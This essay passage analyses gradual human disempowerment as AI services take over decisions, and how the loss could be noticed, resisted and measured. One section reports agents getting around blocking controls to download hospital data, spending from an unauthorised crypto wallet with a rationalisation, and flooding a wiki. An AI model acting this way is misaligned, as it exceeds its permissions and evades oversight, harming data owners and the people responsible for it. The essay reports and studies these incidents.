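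A business under pressure to cut costs may see these 20 people as waste. For this reason, governments sometimes require companies to keep a fallback. Since 2021, Sweden has required its largest banks to provide cash services, although most Swedes rarely use cash. A similar rule could require insurers or hospitals to decide a minimum share of cases without AI.

Using several suppliers protects against a different problem, dependence on a single company. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-assignment software couldn't catch up. An office with a second supplier can keep working if the first fails, and can switch if the first raises its prices.

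With three suppliers but no caseworkers, the office could not return to human decisions, but it might still preserve a good deal of human influence. If the public wants more generous rules on late forms, the office needs a supplier that will apply them, and it is more likely to find one when suppliers compete. This works only if the suppliers differ. Three services built on the same language model could all misread the same letters, and the office would gain little by switching.

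## Whether the loss would be noticed and resisted

Spare caseworkers and rival suppliers help only if somebody decides to use them. Someone first has to notice that people have lost influence, and then enough others have to care and have the means to force a change. Noticing alone may achieve little. Robodebt's own staff spotted its errors early but couldn't stop it.

### A hundred steps of one per cent

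Suppose companies and ministries hand a hundred functions to AI services, one after another, and each handover takes away 1% of whatever influence the public still has. The public would keep 90% of its original influence after ten handovers, 61% after fifty and 37% after a hundred. No handover looks worse than the one before, so there is no obvious moment to object.

Each step also has its own justification. An insurer that automates its claims saves money and pays most customers faster. It leaves the 1% out of its calculation because other people bear that loss. Even a manager who did count it might reasonably decide that faster payments were worth more. A hundred managers could all be right about their own step, and the public might still have refused all the steps together if given the choice.

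Nobody is responsible for dealing with the overall loss of influence. A claimant can appeal against a refusal, but no office handles complaints that people have less say than they used to. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. If a service saves an insurer $5 million a year and slightly reduces the influence of each of a million customers, the insurer will lobby for it and the customers probably won't lobby against it.

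People's idea of what is normal shifts too. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the standard and so missed how far stocks had fallen over a century. If influence falls by 1% at each of the hundred steps and a career spans 25 of them, each generation sees it fall by 22%. The total loss over four generations is 63%, and even the first generation, which sees the largest share, sees only about a third of it.

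The usual indicators of trouble may look excellent while people lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect that economic growth could hide the loss for a long time, since an economy that depends less on people can still produce more every year. Satisfaction surveys may not reveal it either, because users often rate disempowering advice highly.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Their main reason is that companies that profit from replacing workers will use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them grow further. This explains how people could notice the problem and still fail to stop it, but it is a weaker reason to think they wouldn't notice.

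The 37% figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. Some delegations increase people's influence, as when an immigrant uses a translation service to read her tenancy agreement before signing it. If 30 of the 100 steps added 1% instead of removing 1%, about two-thirds of the original influence would remain. The steps may also differ in size, since losing the last person who understands a system matters more than losing the first of fifty. Above all, the calculation assumes no resistance, however much influence people have lost.

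### Why AI agents make the news

The public had many chances to notice AI agents misbehaving in 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. One agent got around controls that had blocked it and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to complete a task. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether it had permission, then justified the spending by calling the funds "effectively abandoned".

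Incidents in which an AI agent breaks a rule make good news stories because they involve a particular company's product on a particular day. They also leave evidence, including the agent's written reasoning and records of its use of tools such as browsers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) discusses how this evidence can help investigators find the cause of an incident, and recommends what information developers should keep for them.

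Governments can respond quickly to such cases. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from an Australian website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the government in September and apologised. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator with the power to fine companies, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

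Albanese called the direct implications of the breach "minor", and the information the agent took is now public. Robodebt did far more harm, yet an earlier Australian government kept it going for years. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a different party was in power and any government finds it easier to act against a foreign company than against its own savings plan. But it suggests that the speed of a response has little to do with the size of the harm.

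Agents' failures can go unnoticed, though. OpenAI added four cases in October, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another episode, which outside researchers uncovered when they found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what its agents had done. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages revealed delays by the Australian government as well.

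Still, the researchers could hardly miss 17,000 unexpected posts once they looked at the wiki. There would be much less to find in an economy of well-behaved services. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, listed 44 cases and scored each by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. The catalogue includes a case only if the agent clearly acted against its user's intention, so it would exclude both Robodebt and a claims program that refuses exactly the claims its directors want it to refuse.

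Australia's planned rules have a similar gap. They would apply only to companies that develop the most advanced models, and would require them to report incidents such as "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. An insurer that bought its claims service from such a company would have nothing to report as long as the service worked.

An economy of AI services would still produce some warnings, because services make mistakes and people complain when they receive a wrong bill. But those warnings become rarer as the services improve. If a service decides a million claims a year, cutting its error rate from 5% to 0.1% reduces wrong decisions from 50,000 to 1,000. Claimants gain no influence over the rules, and the insurer has less reason to keep staff who could take the work back.

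A warning can also come from an argument instead of an accident. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought gradual disempowerment to a national audience and reported researchers' advice to prepare for it now. People can evidently notice the possibility in advance, though they may find it harder to tell whether it has started.

### Jedlička's critique

In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects mainly to the assumption that nothing resists the loss. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Kasirzadeh, of "technological determinism", the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. Both accounts describe many feedback loops in which one loss makes the next more likely, but none in which a loss provokes a reaction that limits it.

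Such reactions arise partly from how people interpret events. If customers believe that a financially sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, the public's response to AI will depend on what people believe it is doing. Jedlička points out that when a company dismisses staff, whether people blame AI matters more than whether AI was the cause. By this reasoning, companies that wrongly attribute redundancies to AI help create opposition to it.

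People also organise around their beliefs. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička thinks today's displaced workers may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled professionals. He imagines "AI-loyalists", including everyone whose livelihood depends on the industry, opposed by "anti-AI radicals" drawn from those who had lost work or autonomy.

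The psychology he appeals to could also either weaken or strengthen resistance. People can grow attached to AI companions and defend them. But according to the theory of "reactance", people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom they value become motivated to win it back.

Countries will also differ. The European Union has strong labour protection, China's government controls both companies and public debate, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. Early choices in each place, such as whether developers release their models openly, will constrain later ones. Jedlička therefore expects several different futures, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that could become global and permanent.

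He then separates two events that writers usually treat as one. The "technological singularity" is the arrival of radically more capable AI. The "social singularity" is an upheaval that people cause because they expect that arrival, and it could come first. People frightened by a prediction of disempowerment could then keep it from coming true.

The critique identifies a real omission but exaggerates it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider that people might use the state and culture to protect their economic position, but argue that the attempt would weaken as companies gained influence over both. Jedlička himself notes that they expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution. The disagreement is therefore largely about how strong resistance would be, and his historical examples don't settle that. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and power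 looms remained in use. After the Swing Riots, 19 people were hanged and about 500 were transported to Australia, yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years.

Adding resistance to the earlier calculation changes the result considerably. Suppose that after each step people win back a fraction r of the influence they have lost so far. If r is 5%, their influence settles at about 84% of its original level. If r is 1%, about 57% remains after a hundred steps, and influence eventually settles near 50%. In this calculation, even weak resistance prevents a complete loss as long as it continues.

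But resistance takes influence, so r may shrink as people lose influence. If r is proportional to the influence they have left and starts at 5%, influence still settles at about 81%. If r starts at 1%, half of their influence remains after a hundred steps, but the decline never stops. The outcome then depends on how strong resistance is early on, so it is important that people notice the loss while they can still do something about it.

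Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time until unrest broke out, apparently from nowhere. If the authorities suppressed the unrest, they could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they have usually done so before.

### What people have resisted so far

Some of the resistance in late 2026 was to data centres. Opponents blamed them for higher electricity bills, heavy water use and air pollution, and in November American voters backed local ballot measures to restrict them.

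Voters' opposition to data centres is clear evidence against the view that the public is passive. They used explicit control against some of the richest companies in the world. But they objected to harms they could see or bills they expected to pay. A data centre has an address and a planning application, so its neighbours know what to oppose and when. A town can reject a data centre while software running in another state still decides its residents' benefit claims.

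The votes could protect human influence indirectly, by making computing scarcer and services more expensive. The effect would probably be small, because companies can build elsewhere and a service that costs a hundredth as much as a person would still be cheap at twice the price. Voters who win lower electricity bills may also see no need to push further.

Union agreements come closer to protecting influence itself. Jedlička mentions the Writers Guild of America, whose film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Their contract lets writers use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require them to. The company must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. Both clauses concern who decides how the work gets done, as well as who gets paid. American dockworkers ended their 2024 strike without settling the question of automation. In early 2025, they ratified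 a contract that keeps a ban on fully automated equipment but lets ports add machines that people operate.

Both groups had unusual leverage because their employers couldn't quickly replace them. They also bargained only for themselves. The writers' contract gives viewers no say over what a streaming service recommends, and no union represents people who apply for a loan. Agreements like these may therefore best protect influence in the occupations where people still have most of it.

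There is some evidence that people value influence for its own sake. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found in a 2014 experiment that participants gave up some expected earnings to keep the right to make a decision themselves. In a poll by Michael Ashcroft on the day of Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership, 49% of Leave voters said their main reason was the principle that decisions about the UK should be made in the UK. Many had heard warnings that leaving would make them poorer.

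People do sometimes resist a loss of influence, even when resisting leaves them worse off. But the British campaign had a single institution to blame, decades of newspaper stories about it, and a yes-or-no vote, all of which delegation to AI services lacks. The participants in the experiment also knew exactly which decision they would lose. People probably resist visible harms more readily than lost influence mainly because lost influence is hard to see, and less because they don't care about it. If so, making the loss more visible would help people resist it.

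### Urgent crises and slow erosion

People who see the problem still have to get it onto a crowded agenda. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, argues that governments prefer visible crises to slow structural risks, and that this preference drives disempowerment. "Post-AGI" means after the arrival of AI that matches human abilities in general.

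The argument has three steps. First, AI systems that select and amplify information to win attention make short-term, emotional issues look more urgent than long-term ones, and governments move money and staff accordingly. Second, each crisis takes experts away from prevention. An economist who forecasts slow risks, for example, quits because emergencies keep interrupting her work. Eventually her office can't plan ahead even if ministers ask it to. Third, the values people originally wrote into the AI systems remain because nobody has the capacity left to challenge them. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve recommendations they can't evaluate.

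AI agents that regularly cause incidents might distract governments from the services that work. Suppose a parliamentary committee can hold 20 hearings a year and always deals with crises first. With 18 crises a year, it has two hearings left for slow problems. One more crisis, a rise of less than 6%, halves the attention that slow problems receive, and a rise of about 11% eliminates it.

In Sahoo's simulation of this process, people's capacity to govern falls below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years if governments do nothing, and in 25 to 35 years if they give people ways to contest decisions and reserve some attention for high-impact problems. These numbers illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it, because they depend on assumptions about how quickly capacity decays, which no government has measured.

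Another problem with the argument is that a crisis can add to a government's capacity as well as use it up. Australia is planning a regulator because of one incident, but the regulator would need permanent staff who can test AI models, and they might later examine ordinary services as well. Robodebt led to recommendations for a body that could audit automated decisions. However, staff hired after a crisis may spend their time preparing for a repeat of it.

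Sahoo's remedies deliberately sacrifice efficiency. Institutions that work on prevention would have constitutionally protected budgets, which politicians could change only with a large majority, so that emergencies could not use up the money. People would have to deliberate on some important decisions themselves, even where AI could decide better, so that they don't forget how. Regions and generations would keep separate forums for debating values. The protected budgets look the most practical. National statistical offices already publish unemployment figures on a fixed timetable, and someone could measure human influence on a similar schedule.

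### What to measure

Slow changes are easier to notice when someone measures them regularly. In 1958 the chemist Charles Keeling began recording carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii. The level rose by only about a quarter of one per cent a year, too little for anyone to feel, but within a few years his graph showed the trend beyond doubt. Governments were still slow to act, so good measurement does not guarantee a response. The influence people keep as they delegate to AI services is also much harder to measure than carbon dioxide, because it has no natural unit.

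Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. All of them would be useful, and each would miss something.

| Indicator | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Leverage that disappears late and suddenly, and how wages are divided |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Directors who formally decide but always take the first option on the list |
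| Money that AI systems spend without supervision | Spending that someone approves without reading |
| Share of popular content that AI creates | People who write to suit a ranking algorithm |
| How common and deep relationships with AI are | Services that shape opinions without anyone feeling attached to them |
| Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it | Short laws that leave the details to software |
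| AI's role in courts, policymaking and propaganda | Whether the people who configure the AI answer to voters |

Most of these indicators measure how much AI does, not how much outcomes depend on what people want. The hospital director in the earlier example had full influence over a plan that software had largely prepared, provided the software followed her aims. An indicator could therefore rise without any loss of influence, or stay flat during a real loss if people kept signing decisions they no longer understood.

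*Memetic Capture* has since specified its cultural index in more detail, and its definitions show how hard the task is. It measures control over the distribution of culture by the share of selection decisions that people meaningfully oversee, giving more weight to channels with larger audiences. Oversight counts as meaningful if a person has the authority to override the algorithm and does so more often than a set minimum. But an editor rarely needs to override an algorithm that follows her wishes closely, so she could fail the test despite having plenty of influence, while another editor could pass by rejecting every twentieth post at random.

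The index measures diversity using Shannon entropy, which is higher when output is spread more evenly across categories such as languages. Suppose people in a country publish 70% of their work in the national language and 10% in each of three foreign ones, which gives an entropy of about 1.36 bits. The country gets the highest score if AI-made work has at least the same entropy. But the entropy would be identical if AI published 70% in one of the foreign languages and only 10% in the national one, so the index would not detect a steep decline in the national language's share of new work.

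*Who's in Charge?* went further in practice by measuring real conversations on a large scale. A company could repeat this measurement every month but would learn nothing about people's influence over banks or ministries. The paper describes the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear as "more permanent, structural, and pervasive".

A single score for the whole of society would hide too much. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their scale from 0 to 1 doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A score of 0.5 could describe a country where everyone has lost half their influence, or one where half the people have lost all of theirs. They add that any such assessment involves judging which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

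Political scientists have tried to measure political influence by comparing what people want with what governments do. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States between 1981 and 2002. The government adopted about 18% of changes when only a fifth of affluent Americans supported them, and about 45% when four-fifths did. Once Gilens and Page allowed for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the preferences of average citizens made almost no difference. Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, which makes it hard to tell whose views the government is following.

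This is close to the definition of influence used here, and researchers could repeat the exercise as governments automate. It would also provide a baseline, which matters because average citizens may have had less influence before AI than people assume. But the method needs data on hundreds of decisions over many years, so it would detect a decline late.

Even a good yearly index of human influence would be slow to detect a decline. Suppose each year's figure has a standard error of 2 points and true influence falls by 1 point a year. The difference between two years' figures then has a standard error of about 2.8 points. A statistician comparing two years could be reasonably confident that a fall was real only once it reached about 5.5 points, which would take roughly six years.

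Smaller tests could give faster answers. Whenever a legislature changes a rule, an auditor could check how quickly and completely the change reaches individual decisions. If parliament voted that benefit offices must accept late forms from people who were in hospital, the auditor could submit a hundred test cases a month later and count how many were accepted. This would measure people's influence almost directly, because it follows a change in what they want through to the outcome. A responsive service would also count in people's favour, which it would not if influence were measured by the share of work that AI does. But the test would cover only the changes that people think to ask for and manage to get through parliament.
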